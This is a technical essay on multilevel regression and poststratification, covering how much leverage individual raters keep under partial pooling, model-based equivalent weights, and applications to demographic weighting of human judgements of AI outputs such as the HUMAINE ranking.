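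Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left about two respondents per group. They used two additive logistic regressions, one for whether a respondent supported either major candidate and one for whether that candidate was Barack Obama. The census does not record party or past vote, so they took the groups' population shares from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. They did not use the 2012 exit polls because those would not have been available during the campaign.

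The day before the election, the estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the result. The median error across the states and the District of Columbia was 1.8 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5% and the 2012 exit poll gave 48.5%. Across all groups defined by two attributes, such as young Hispanic people or liberal college graduates, the median gap between the estimate and the exit poll was 2.4 points. The largest gaps were in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which the exit poll was also unreliable.

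These results show that MRP can correct a severe skew, but a typical panel of AI raters is harder to correct for two reasons. First, the panel is much smaller. Women made up only 7% of the Xbox sample, but there were still about 24,000 of them, which gave the model plenty of data on how women differed from men. A panel of 1,000 with the same skew would include only 70 women. Second, the Xbox model included party, ideology and previous vote, which predict a presidential vote extremely well, and Si gives much of the credit to such attributes. Age, gender and ethnicity are unlikely to predict nearly as well which of two AI answers someone will prefer.

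## How much influence one rater keeps after partial pooling

In the thousand-rater example, MRP reduces the leverage of a small-group rater from 1 percentage point to 0.25. That is still two and a half times the 0.1 points each rater has without weighting. The calculation uses the normal model and treats the between-group spread τ as fixed.

### Two routes from one answer to the total

When a rater in group *j* changes a no to a yes, the group's observed mean rises by $1/n_j$, as it does under raw weighting, but in the normal model the change affects the population estimate in two ways.

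One way a rater influences the result is through their own group's estimate. The group's observed mean has a weight of only $\lambda_j$ in that estimate, so a one-point increase in one rater's score raises the estimate by $\lambda_j/n_j$. Poststratification then multiplies this increase by the group's population share, $P_j$.

A rater also affects the total through the common mean. Each group's weight in the common mean is proportional to its pooling factor, so raising one rater's score in group *j* by one point raises the common mean by $\lambda_j/n_j$ divided by the sum of all the pooling factors. Group *k* takes a share $1-\lambda_k$ of its estimate from the common mean, and the population-weighted average of these shares is the fraction of the rise that reaches the total.

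Adding the two routes gives the rater's leverage:

$$\ell_j^{\text{MRP}} = \frac{\lambda_j}{n_j}\left[P_j + \frac{\sum_k P_k(1-\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k}\right]$$

In the example, one small-group rater raises the group's observed mean by 25 points. With a pooling factor of 0.14, this directly raises the group's estimate by 3.4 points, which adds 0.14 points to the population estimate because the group is 4% of the population. The rater also affects every group's estimate through the common mean. The small group supplies 3.7% of that mean, so the mean rises by 0.9 points. The small group takes 86% of its estimate from the common mean and the large groups take 9% of theirs, an average of 12% over the population, so the rise in the common mean adds another 0.11 points to the population estimate.

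| Leverage in percentage points | Own group | Common mean | MRP total | Raw weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group rater | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Large-group rater | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.096 |

The leverages still add up to 1. The four small-group raters together hold 1% of the influence, compared with 4% under raw weighting and 0.4% with no weighting. The 3 percentage points they lose relative to raw weighting are spread across the other 996 raters, so each gains very little. About a third of a small-group rater's 0.25 points comes from changing the large groups' estimates, which the rater would not affect under raw weighting.

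Partial pooling reduces one rater's influence enough to matter in a close comparison. No single rater could reverse a result of 50.5%, whereas a rater from a small group could do so under raw weighting.

Partial pooling also makes the estimate less noisy. If every group is evenly split, the four small-group raters account for 2.5% of the sampling variance, down from 30%. The thousand raters give about as much precision as 991 unweighted ones, compared with 755 under raw weighting. These figures measure only chance variation in who was recruited and exclude the error that pooling introduces when the small group really differs from the others.

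### Why very small groups no longer cause extreme leverage

The first factor in the formula, $\lambda_j/n_j$, equals $1/(n_j + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$, which is $1/(n_j + 25)$ in the example. The added 25 shrinks this factor only slightly for a group of 249 raters but greatly for a group of four.

If only one of the four small-group raters had taken part, that person would have had 4 points of leverage under raw weighting but only 0.29 under MRP. The MRP figure is barely more than each of the four has now, because a single answer counts as weak evidence in the model however many people the rater represents.

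The same limit applies when the analyst divides groups more finely. Under raw weighting, splitting the small group into one man and three women gave the man 2 points of leverage and each woman 0.67. With MRP, the man has 0.20 points and each woman 0.19, if τ stays at 0.10.

How much protection MRP offers depends on the between-group spread:

| Between-group spread (τ) | Leverage of a small-group rater |
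|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 points |
| 0.05 | 0.14 points |
| 0.10 | 0.25 points |
| 0.20 | 0.50 points |
| No pooling | 1.0 point |

When the spread between groups is zero, every rater counts equally. As the spread grows, the result approaches raw demographic weighting. An analyst who expects groups to differ a lot must therefore accept that each rater in a small group will have more influence.

If the analyst estimates τ from the same answers, changing one answer can also change τ and therefore every group's pooling factor. The formula leaves out this effect, which matters most when there are few groups.

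### Equivalent weights

Multiplying a rater's leverage by the number of raters gives an equivalent weight, on the same scale as survey weights that average 1. In the example, partial pooling takes a small-group rater from a raw weight of 10 to an equivalent weight of 2.5, and a large-group rater from 0.96 to 0.99.

Gelman derived such weights for linear models in his 2007 article, and dividing his exact formula for the normal model by $n$ gives the leverage formula above. The derivation for ordinary linear regression is short. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each rater and a column for each regression term, and let $y$ be the list of answers. The estimated coefficients are

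$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the answers. Each group's prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients, and the population estimate is a weighted average of the predictions. The estimate is therefore itself a weighted sum of the answers:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w^\top = n\,P^\top X^{\text{pop}}(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

Here $P$ lists the groups' population shares, and $X^{\text{pop}}$ has a row of regression terms for each group. The answers do not appear in the formula for $w$. The weights average 1 because adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to the estimate.

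A regression with only a constant gives everyone a weight of 1. A regression with a separate term for every group reproduces raw weighting. A multilevel regression falls between the two. For the normal model, Gelman gives a simple approximation:

$$w_j \approx \lambda_j\,\frac{P_j}{n_j/n} + (1-\lambda_j)\times 1$$

Partial pooling shrinks the weights toward 1 by about the same factor as it shrinks the group estimates toward the common mean. For a rater in the small group, this approximation gives 0.14 × 10 + 0.86 × 1, or about 2.2, compared with the exact value of 2.5. The approximation works best when a group's size is unrelated to how well the sample covers it, but in the example the smallest group is also the only badly under-sampled one.

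Not every regression term shrinks in this way. Gelman fitted increasingly detailed models to a 1988 election poll by CBS and the *New York Times*. The multilevel models gave sex, ethnicity and their interaction flat priors, so models with only those terms produced the same weights as ordinary regression. Adding age and education, with four categories each, still left the weights close to the ordinary ones, because four categories give little information about how much to pool. The weights became visibly smoother only when he added the 16 combinations of age and education.

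Even under MRP, a rater from an ethnic group with few raters can keep a large weight if the model estimates that group's effect with little or no pooling. The rater's influence depends on which terms the analyst lets the model pool, and how strongly.

Equivalent weights can also be negative, which cannot happen in the normal model with a single common mean. Suppose the analyst fits a straight line relating age to the answer. The raters' average age is 30, with a standard deviation of 10 years, but the population's average age is 45. The weight of a rater aged $x$ is then

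$$1 + \frac{(45-30)(x-30)}{10^2}$$

A rater's influence on the population estimate is 4 for a 50-year-old and −0.5 for a 20-year-old. If the 20-year-old changes a no to a yes, the fitted line rises at young ages and falls at older ones. The population is older than the sample, so its estimate falls.

In his 2026 blog post *MrPlew*, Gelman says negative weights can make statistical sense but would be awkward to hand to other users of a survey. They are a more serious problem for preference data, because a rater who votes for answer A may make A less likely to win.

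### Extending the weights to logistic models

With logistic regression, no fixed set of weights reproduces the estimate. The inverse logit function is curved, so the effect of changing one answer depends on the other answers. Gelman suspected in 2007 that a linear approximation would work, but did not develop one.

Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) provide such a method in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*. They call the weights "MrP locally equivalent weights" (MrPlew). They define a rater's weight as the number of raters times the derivative of the population estimate with respect to that rater's answer. This derivative is the rate at which the estimate changes when the answer changes slightly. Raters can only answer 0 or 1 to a yes/no question, but the model's equations also work for values in between, such as 0.01.

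For logistic regression, the derivative has a convenient form:

$$w_i = n\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta_{\text{MRP}}}{\partial y_i} = n\,\text{Cov}(\eta_i,\ \theta)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the sum of the regression terms for rater *i*, before the inverse logit turns it into a probability, and $\theta$ is the population average that the model implies. The covariance is taken over the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of coefficients is given the data.

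The software for fitting these models normally produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients, called posterior draws. The analyst calculates $\eta_i$ and $\theta$ for each draw, then measures how much the two rise and fall together across draws. A slightly higher answer from a rater makes draws with a high $\eta_i$ more plausible. The estimate then rises if those draws also tend to have a high population average, and falls if they tend to have a low one, in which case the rater's weight is negative.

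Without the factor $n$, the covariance is the rater's leverage for small changes. Giordano and colleagues can therefore calculate every rater's leverage from one fitted model instead of refitting it for each rater. In the normal model with fixed τ, the corresponding covariance divided by $\sigma^2$ gives exactly the formula used for the thousand raters.

*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* derives the corresponding formula for logistic regression without Bayesian methods. It splits the weight into the effect of an answer on the coefficients and the effect of the coefficients on the population estimate. These effects can work in opposite directions, which again explains negative weights. A large weight of either sign means the estimate is sensitive to that person's answer.

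### Three surveys reanalysed

Giordano and colleagues compared MRP with raking in three existing surveys. They merged small categories before raking so that each contained at least 5% of the respondents. In the two national analyses, for example, they replaced states with four broad regions for raking, while MRP kept the individual states.

| | Name change | Same-sex marriage | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
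| Respondents | 4,364 | 6,341 | 4,803 |
| Target | United States | California | United States |
| Survey average | 46.2% | 33.3% | 53.9% |
| Raking estimate | 26.3% | 34.5% | 52.2% |
| MRP estimate | 28.8% | 45.7% | 52.2% |
| Sampling standard deviation | MRP 24% lower | MRP nearly triple | Close |

The sampling standard deviation measures how much an estimate would vary if the survey were repeated with new respondents. Giordano and colleagues estimated it for MRP from the equivalent weights. They checked these estimates by refitting the models to resampled and simulated data, and the results agreed closely.

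The name-change survey asked women recruited through Twitter whether they had kept their surnames when they married men. The respondents differed greatly from the US population, and both methods lowered the estimate by more than 17 points. Raking gave many women weights above 30, similar to the highest relative weight given to the young man in the USC/*Los Angeles Times* poll. In a sample of this size, one woman with a weight of 30 has about 0.7 points of leverage, compared with 0.02 for the average respondent.

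The MRP weights clustered much more closely around zero than the raking weights did, and a substantial share of the MRP weights were negative. Giordano and colleagues report that the estimate's standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, was 1.06 for MRP and 1.39 for raking. Without that scaling, the standard deviations are about 1.6 and 2.1 percentage points. Raking would need roughly 70% more respondents to match MRP's precision.

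This is the clearest case of MRP avoiding extreme weights in a badly skewed sample. It does not show which estimate was more accurate, because nobody knows the true national figure, and a less variable estimate can still be biased.

The same-sex marriage survey gives the opposite result. It combined five national polls from 2004, and the target was support in California alone. The raking variables included no geography, so raking adjusted the national sample to California's demographic mix but treated demographically similar people in every state as interchangeable. The raked estimate was 34.5%, close to the national survey average of 33.3%.

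MRP included the respondent's state, so it gave Californians much more weight. Because it relied on fewer people, its estimate was more variable, but it could also move much further from the national average. Raking's lower variability is a doubtful advantage if Californians differ from demographically similar people elsewhere.

The thousand-rater example shows the same trade-off. A rater's leverage always depends on which population the estimate describes, so suppose the analyst wants to estimate the small group's opinion instead of the whole population's. Under MRP, each of the group's four members has 4.2 points of leverage on that estimate, about a sixth of the 25 points each has on the group's observed mean, but more than 40 times one rater's leverage on the average of all thousand.

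Some states, especially in the Midwest, had negative total weight in the California estimate. California and Pennsylvania had negative weight instead when Giordano and colleagues changed the target to Missouri. This is plausibly because the model uses each state's religious composition and Democratic vote share. As with the tilting line for age, more support in a conservative state would flatten the estimated relationship between politics and support for same-sex marriage, which would lower the prediction for a liberal state.

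In the election survey, respondents chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the 2020 presidential race. Both methods changed the estimate by less than 2 points, and their weights and standard deviations were similar. When an ordinary adjustment does not need extreme weights, individual respondents have little outsized influence for MRP to reduce.

### The New York wellbeing study

Dividing respondents into many small groups can leave some groups with only one person. In *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference*, Si, Trangucci and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,002 New Yorkers' ratings of their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Combining age, ethnicity, education and income relative to the poverty line produced 500 cells, of which 359 contained respondents. There were 86 people in one cell and only one person in each of 92 others.

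Ratings within a cell had a standard deviation of 1.93, compared with 0.79 between cells. The pooling formula therefore gave the model's prediction for a cell about as much weight as six respondents in that cell. The pooling factors ranged from 0.11 to 0.90 and averaged 0.30, so a typical cell's estimate came mostly from other cells.

Si, Trangucci and colleagues calculated weights from this model and compared them with two conventional sets:

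| | Model-based weights | Raking | Raw weighting on all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight divided by smallest | 3.9 | 81 | 275 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Average life satisfaction | 7.23 | 7.24 | 7.30 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Partial pooling removed most of the extreme weights but changed the citywide average very little. With so many respondents, the standard error was small under every method. A common approximation of the design effect is 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation divided by their mean. Dividing the 2,002 respondents by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 1,800 with the model-based weights, 1,400 with raking and 1,200 with raw weighting.

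The methods differed more in small subgroups, such as the survey's 57 Black New Yorkers with incomes below half the poverty line. Predicting this group's average directly from the model gave 7.01, with a standard error of 0.18. The three sets of weights gave 7.16 to 7.30, with standard errors of 0.26 to 0.29. The direct prediction was more precise because it used the model's estimates for all the relevant cells, including those with no respondents.

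A 2026 post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* summarises the simulations in the same article. Direct MRP estimates performed best, followed by weights derived from MRP, then conventional weights. An analyst who has already fitted the model should therefore usually report its predictions. The derived weights remain useful for checking how much each person contributed.

### What equivalent weights can miss

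A conventional survey uses one set of weights for all its questions, but the equivalent weights from a multilevel model change with the question because the spread between groups changes. In the thousand-rater example, a rater from a small group would have 0.14 points of leverage on a question where the spread is 0.05, and 0.50 points where it is 0.20. The same rater could therefore have little influence on a comparison of two coding answers and much more on a comparison of two answers about religion.

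Gelman considers it reasonable for weights to differ by question, since different attributes matter for different questions. If users need a single set, he suggests calculating weights for several questions and averaging them. Si, Trangucci and colleagues instead recommend comparing the sets and, if they lead to different conclusions, choosing the one that gives the most reasonable results. That could let the analyst's expectations influence the answer. In a ranking of AI models, it would be safer to choose the questions and the averaging rule before seeing the results.

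Weights designed for the whole population may also work poorly for part of it. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* drew 300 samples of 3,000 people from a simulated population spread over 16 cities. Its logistic weights had a typical error of 1.4 points for the overall percentage, compared with 2.4 points for conventional design weights. But for several cities, estimates using the logistic weights varied more between samples. The model behind these weights had no partial pooling, so this result applies to reusing the weights for subgroups and not to MRP.

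MrPlew weights also describe only small changes. Giordano and colleagues tested this by changing many answers at once, refitting the model and comparing the new estimate with the weights' straight-line prediction. The predictions were accurate in the name-change survey, where they changed up to 2% of the answers, but poor in the same-sex marriage survey, where they changed up to 10%. Even the smallest set of changes they tried in the marriage survey produced an estimate far from the predicted one.

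The large errors in that survey came from pushing the answers of one education category in the same direction. Changing the same number of randomly chosen answers caused little curvature. A weight may therefore describe one rater's leverage well but poorly predict the combined effect of several raters. Giordano and colleagues do not know why the approximation failed in one survey and not the other. They recommend using the weights to find potentially worrying changes, then refitting the model to check them.

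Even when each individual has low leverage, a combination of attributes can still have the wrong total weight. In the name-change survey, MRP closely matched the population totals for age, education and other separate attributes. But the weights of women with postgraduate education who had married in 2009 or later had a negative sum. If all of these women had become slightly more likely to keep their surnames, the national figure would have risen and the MRP estimate would have fallen. Raking gave this combination about the right weight, although it also adjusted only for the separate attributes.

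The model's average error for these women was only 0.2 percentage points, so the negative weight probably did little harm to the estimate. Adding the missing interaction improved the balance and left the estimate almost unchanged. The original model fit this survey's answers adequately, but it would have responded badly to a shift in this group's opinions.

The same-sex marriage model had more serious imbalances. For several age and education categories, its weighted totals were further from California's population than the unweighted sample's were, which a July 2026 post in *Survey Statistics* calls surprising. This may be partly because logistic regression works on the log-odds scale. Even a correct logistic model does not generally match the population's attribute totals exactly, so an imbalance is a reason to examine the model but does not prove it wrong.

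Gelman sees the imbalance as a natural result of smoothing, because raking can fit a sample too closely and MRP is a smoother version of it. Giordano disagrees in a comment on Gelman's post. He argues that raking is meant to describe how the sample differs from the population, whereas MRP is meant to describe how people answer, and a good model of one can be a poor model of the other. Gelman's description fits the thousand-rater example well, where each MRP weight lies between the raw weight and roughly 1. Giordano's fits the logistic analyses better, because smoothing between positive weights cannot produce the negative weights found there.

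## Fitting the method to judgements of AI outputs

In the thousand-rater example, each person answers one question, but people who rate AI models usually answer many, about different prompts and different pairs of models. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other. The regression therefore needs terms for the models or items being compared and for individual raters, as well as for the raters' groups.

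### Turning pairwise choices into skill scores

Twenty-eight AI models make 378 possible pairs, far too many to estimate separately in each demographic group. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, instead gives each AI model a single skill score. The chance that a rater prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between the two models' scores.

Raters may also call a comparison a tie. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson version of the model allows for this with a third outcome:

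$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad p_B = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B, and $\nu$ measures how readily raters declare ties. Dividing the first probability by the last gives odds of $e^{2\eta}$, which do not depend on $\nu$.

With an advantage of 0.2, for example, 60% of the raters who pick a winner pick A. If $\nu$ is 0.22, 54% of all raters choose A, 36% choose B and 10% call a tie. If $\nu$ is 3.8, the figures are 21%, 14% and 65%. The second question needs about two and a half times as many comparisons to measure the advantage equally well, because fewer of them produce a winner.

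### HUMAINE

The closest published application of MRP to AI outputs is HUMAINE, the model ranking mentioned earlier. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, the research participant company where they work. The 22 demographic groups are three age bands and four ethnic categories in both the US and the UK, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. These groups overlap, since everyone has an age, an ethnicity and usually a political leaning.

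Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower questions, with ties allowed throughout. This produced 119,890 judgements, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgements each. An algorithm ran a separate tournament for each group and favoured pairings whose outcome was hard to predict, but the final analysis pooled all the comparisons.

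That analysis makes a model's advantage depend on who is judging:

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B)$$

Each model has a baseline skill $\theta$. The term $u$ adds up three adjustments to that skill, for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. As in the regression models described earlier, partial pooling pulls the adjustments toward zero.

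To rank the models for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average each model's adjustments, weighted by population share, and add the result to its baseline skill. Because the effects are additive, they need only the totals for each attribute, not the size of every combination of attributes. They describe the shares as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from elsewhere.

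Ordinary MRP predicts each group's votes and then averages them. HUMAINE averages skills across groups first and then converts the average into votes, which can give a different winner when groups disagree sharply. Suppose A is preferred by 95% of a group that makes up 40% of the population, and by 15% of the remaining 60%. Averaging votes gives A 47%, but averaging on the skill scale gives A 53%, because near-unanimity counts for more on that scale. When groups differ by only a few points, the two methods give almost the same answer.

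Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Age divided the raters most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it fell to fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

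Ranks can exaggerate small differences when many models have similar scores, so a shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a few percentage points in the votes. Participants also chose their own topics, so if older people asked more about health, their ranking would partly reflect how well each model answers health questions.

Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% of the time when comparing trust, ethics and safety. The AI models may have been similar in this respect, or most conversations may have given people no reason to think about safety. Ties for overall winner also rose with age, from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. The statistical model has one tie parameter per question and applies it to everyone, so it cannot directly represent this increase with age.

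Petrova and colleagues used the tie rates to check whether the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Interactions between two attributes accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates across combinations. Much of this may be noise. The smallest US combinations had about 170 observations, so a tie rate of 10% would have a standard error of 2.3 points, while the largest US interaction was 2.0 points. The largest UK interaction was 8.5 points, but there were only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

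HUMAINE keeps the additive model partly to avoid overfitting, since nearly half the three-way combinations had fewer than 100 observations. Partial pooling of the interactions could also prevent overfitting, and the paper suggests trying it in future work. The published model cannot detect a preference specific to, say, older Asian Americans.

An earlier release, *HUMAINE* (September 2025), gave slightly different results. It covered 27 models and 21,352 comparisons, and put the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at about 97%. It described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, whereas the 2026 paper has slightly larger rank shifts for politics than for ethnicity. Both releases used the same statistical model and priors, and both found the most disagreement between age groups.

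### How strongly HUMAINE's prior favours small differences

HUMAINE measures between-group spread on the skill scale, with a separate $\tau$ for each attribute and question. The prior for each $\tau$ is an exponential distribution with parameter 12, so its density is highest at zero. The prior has a mean of 1/12, or 0.083, with half of its probability below 0.058 and only 5% above 0.25.

These values can be converted into percentage points. Models A and B each have their own adjustment for an attribute, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives the standard deviation in $\eta$. For an evenly matched pair, a small change in $\eta$ changes A's share of the decided votes by half as much. One attribute therefore produces a standard deviation of about $0.41\,\tau$ in that share, and three attributes with the same $\tau$ produce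 about $0.71\,\tau$.

| Value of τ on the skill scale | Position in the prior | Spread from one attribute | Spread from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | Median | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 0.083 | Mean | 3.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 0.25 | Exceeded 5% of the time | 10 points | 17 points |

HUMAINE also centres the adjustments so that they average zero across groups, which makes these figures slightly smaller.

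The thousand-rater example assumes a between-group spread of 10 points. HUMAINE's prior gives about a one-in-twenty chance that age alone produces a spread that large, and about a one-in-five chance that the three attributes together do, so it favours small differences fairly strongly. With a spread of 4.1 points, the pooling factor of the group of four would fall from 0.14 to 0.03, so the group's own answers would hardly affect its estimate.

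HUMAINE has enough data to partly override the prior. Each model appears in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per demographic group, so its share of wins in that group has a standard error of about 4 points. If the spread for age were at the prior's median, a model's adjustment for an age group would typically move that share by less than 2 points, and the pooling factor would be about 0.15. But HUMAINE estimates each spread from 28 models at once, and a consistent pattern across them could push the estimate well above the median. The paper reports the age effect in ranks, not as a fitted $\tau$, so the actual amount of pooling is unclear.

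A project with a few hundred raters should check this prior before reusing it, because the prior alone could lead the analyst to conclude that groups barely differ.

### An earlier study of chatbot safety

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues applied Bayesian multilevel models to human judgements of AI before HUMAINE did. Their data covered 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke an early chatbot into saying something unsafe. The 252 raters came from the US and India, and between 60 and 104 of them judged each conversation. Homan and colleagues reduced each rater's detailed answers about each conversation to a single verdict of safe, unsure or unsafe, which gave 101,286 ratings.

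The model included effects for each conversation and rater, and for age, gender, ethnicity and education. More detailed versions added combinations of ethnicity with the other attributes. The aim was to explain differences between raters, so the analysis did not include poststratification to a population.

Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity mattered mainly in combination with other attributes. Among East Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among White and South Asian raters they reported more. The evidence for the East Asian pattern was stronger, although it came from only 24 raters in total. Adding the combinations barely improved the model's predictions overall.

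Some combinations had almost no raters. For multiracial raters in the "other" education category, the estimated interaction was an odds ratio of 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 23. Several other combinations had intervals about as wide. An interval this wide means that the data contained almost no information and the estimate came from the prior, so the odds ratio of 1.0 is not evidence that the interaction had no effect.

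The study's ten Indigenous raters were a less extreme case. Homan and colleagues report that those without a college education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe. The interval ran from 0.8 to 15.7, so this is at most something to test in a larger study.

The intervals were so wide because the model pooled only the raters and conversations. It gave each demographic combination its own weak prior, whereas MRP would also pool the combinations. If most interactions were small, this pooling would make the intervals for nearly empty combinations much narrower, but those intervals would depend more on the assumption that the combinations resemble the others.

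### How far rater groups differ

Recent studies suggest that demographics usually explain a small part of the disagreement among raters, but a larger part on some political questions. The value of $\tau$ should therefore depend on what the raters are judging.

Demographic groups differ little on average in their judgements of everyday advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in realistic dilemmas, with ten people judging each dilemma. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41 to 42% in the older age groups. No other gap between age groups, nationalities, or men and women was larger. These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.

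Political content produces larger gaps. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured the association between people's demographics and how they labelled social media posts about US elections, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Most associations were small, but ideology had a V of 0.27 with labelling a post as speculation and 0.17 with labelling it as hate speech.

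For a yes/no label, V squared is the share of the variance that lies between groups, about 7% for speculation. Multiplying V by the label's standard deviation, which is at most 50 points, gives the spread between groups.

Individual items can divide people much more. In one conversation from Homan and colleagues' study, a user mentioned looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Only about two dozen people from each group rated it, and the researchers chose it as an illustration, so a gap this large may not be typical.

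| Judgement | Groups compared | Between-group spread |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic advice, averaged over dilemmas | Age | 2 points |
| Hate speech in election posts | Ideology | Up to 8.5 points |
| Speculation in election posts | Ideology | Up to 13.5 points |
| The lynching conversation | Black and White raters | 17 points |

In the thousand-rater example, a rater from a small group would have a leverage of 0.11 points if the spread were 2 points, and 0.34 points if it were 13.5. The assumed spread of 10 points is reasonable for contentious political material but probably too large for ordinary requests.

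Other findings are harder to convert into a spread. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether people labelled them sexist. Demographics and unexplained variation shared the remaining 8%. Groups could still disagree on difficult cases, because most of the 92% could come from tweets that nearly everyone finds sexist or nearly everyone finds harmless, whereas $\tau$ concerns disagreement about the same item.

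*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 220,000 labels for offensive language to study when a language model gives the same label as a human rater. This is only indirect evidence about disagreement between people. A regression using gender, ethnicity and the source dataset had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power. Adding text difficulty, the individual rater's sensitivity and similar factors raised it to 0.213. The only demographic gap that was consistent across all five datasets was between Black and White raters.

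Groups may also differ on some kinds of text and agree on others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (*Who and What?*, 2026) fitted multilevel models with effects for each rater and item, and for many demographic and linguistic features. In two datasets on hate speech and offensive language, no demographic attribute had a clear effect by itself. In the offensiveness data, however, hateful words influenced older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. The models' prior pushes weak effects strongly toward zero, so these results do not rule out small differences between groups. But they suggest that a single age effect for all items would miss some real disagreement.

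### Hundreds of labels from four people

The pooling factor formula used so far assumes that each label comes from a different person. If each of the four small-group raters judges 200 pairs of answers, the group supplies 800 labels. A model that doesn't account for which rater gave each label would treat them as coming from 800 people and barely pool the group's estimate.

A rater effect prevents this. It is a term for each person's own tendency, such as a liking for longer answers, which the model pulls toward the average for the person's group. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of these tendencies within a group, $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance of a single answer, and $m$ the number of answers per rater. The pooling factor becomes

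$$\lambda_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_r^2/n_j + \sigma_e^2/(n_j m)}$$

More answers from the same people reduce only the last term. To reduce the middle one, the analyst must recruit more people.

Suppose raters compare the same two AI models on many prompts, and that within a group the share of prompts on which each person prefers model A has a standard deviation of 20 points. If $\tau$ is 10 points and the total variance of an answer is still 0.25, the pooling factor for the group of four is as follows:

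| Answers per rater | Answers from the group | Ignoring who answered | With rater effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

However many answers the four people give, the pooling factor cannot rise above 0.50 when the model includes rater effects.

Now suppose everyone rates 200 pairs and one member of the small group switches every answer from B to A. Raw weighting would raise A's overall share by 1 point. MRP would raise it by 0.98 points without rater effects and 0.59 points with them. The 0.59-point rise is larger than the 0.25 points for a single question because 200 answers measure a person's own preferences much more reliably than one does.

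Real raters differ a great deal within demographic groups. Homan and colleagues report a rater effect that, converted to their model's scale, has a standard deviation of about 0.8 even after accounting for demographics. If a typical rater has an even chance of calling a conversation safe, a rater one standard deviation more cautious than others with the same demographics would call it safe about 21% of the time, and one who was equally less cautious about 79% of the time. The raters averaged 400 ratings each, so the ten Indigenous raters probably supplied about 4,000, but those ratings still reflect the judgement of only ten people.

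Leaving out rater effects can also inflate the estimate of $\tau$, because a few raters' habits may show up as a difference between groups. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data, which included effects for items but not for raters, found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues did not, and they suggest that including rater effects in their model may explain why.

The data from Taubenfeld and colleagues probably include an example of this. Raters who described their gender as neither male nor female favoured assertiveness 56% of the time but emotion regulation only 33% of the time, while men and women favoured each 47 to 49% of the time. The "other" category supplied only about 100 of the 23,000 ratings. At the average of 42 ratings per person, these would have come from two or three people.

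HUMAINE's model has no rater effects. This probably matters little, because the dataset has only slightly more comparisons than participants. The same model would be risky to use on a typical preference dataset, in which each person rates dozens or hundreds of answers.

### From an estimate to a training signal

Unlike a leaderboard, which uses one score per model, preference training uses a target for each pair of answers. That target can be a soft label, a probability that replaces the raters' individual win-or-loss choices. For each pair, the soft label $\tilde p$ is the poststratified estimate of the share of people who prefer answer A.

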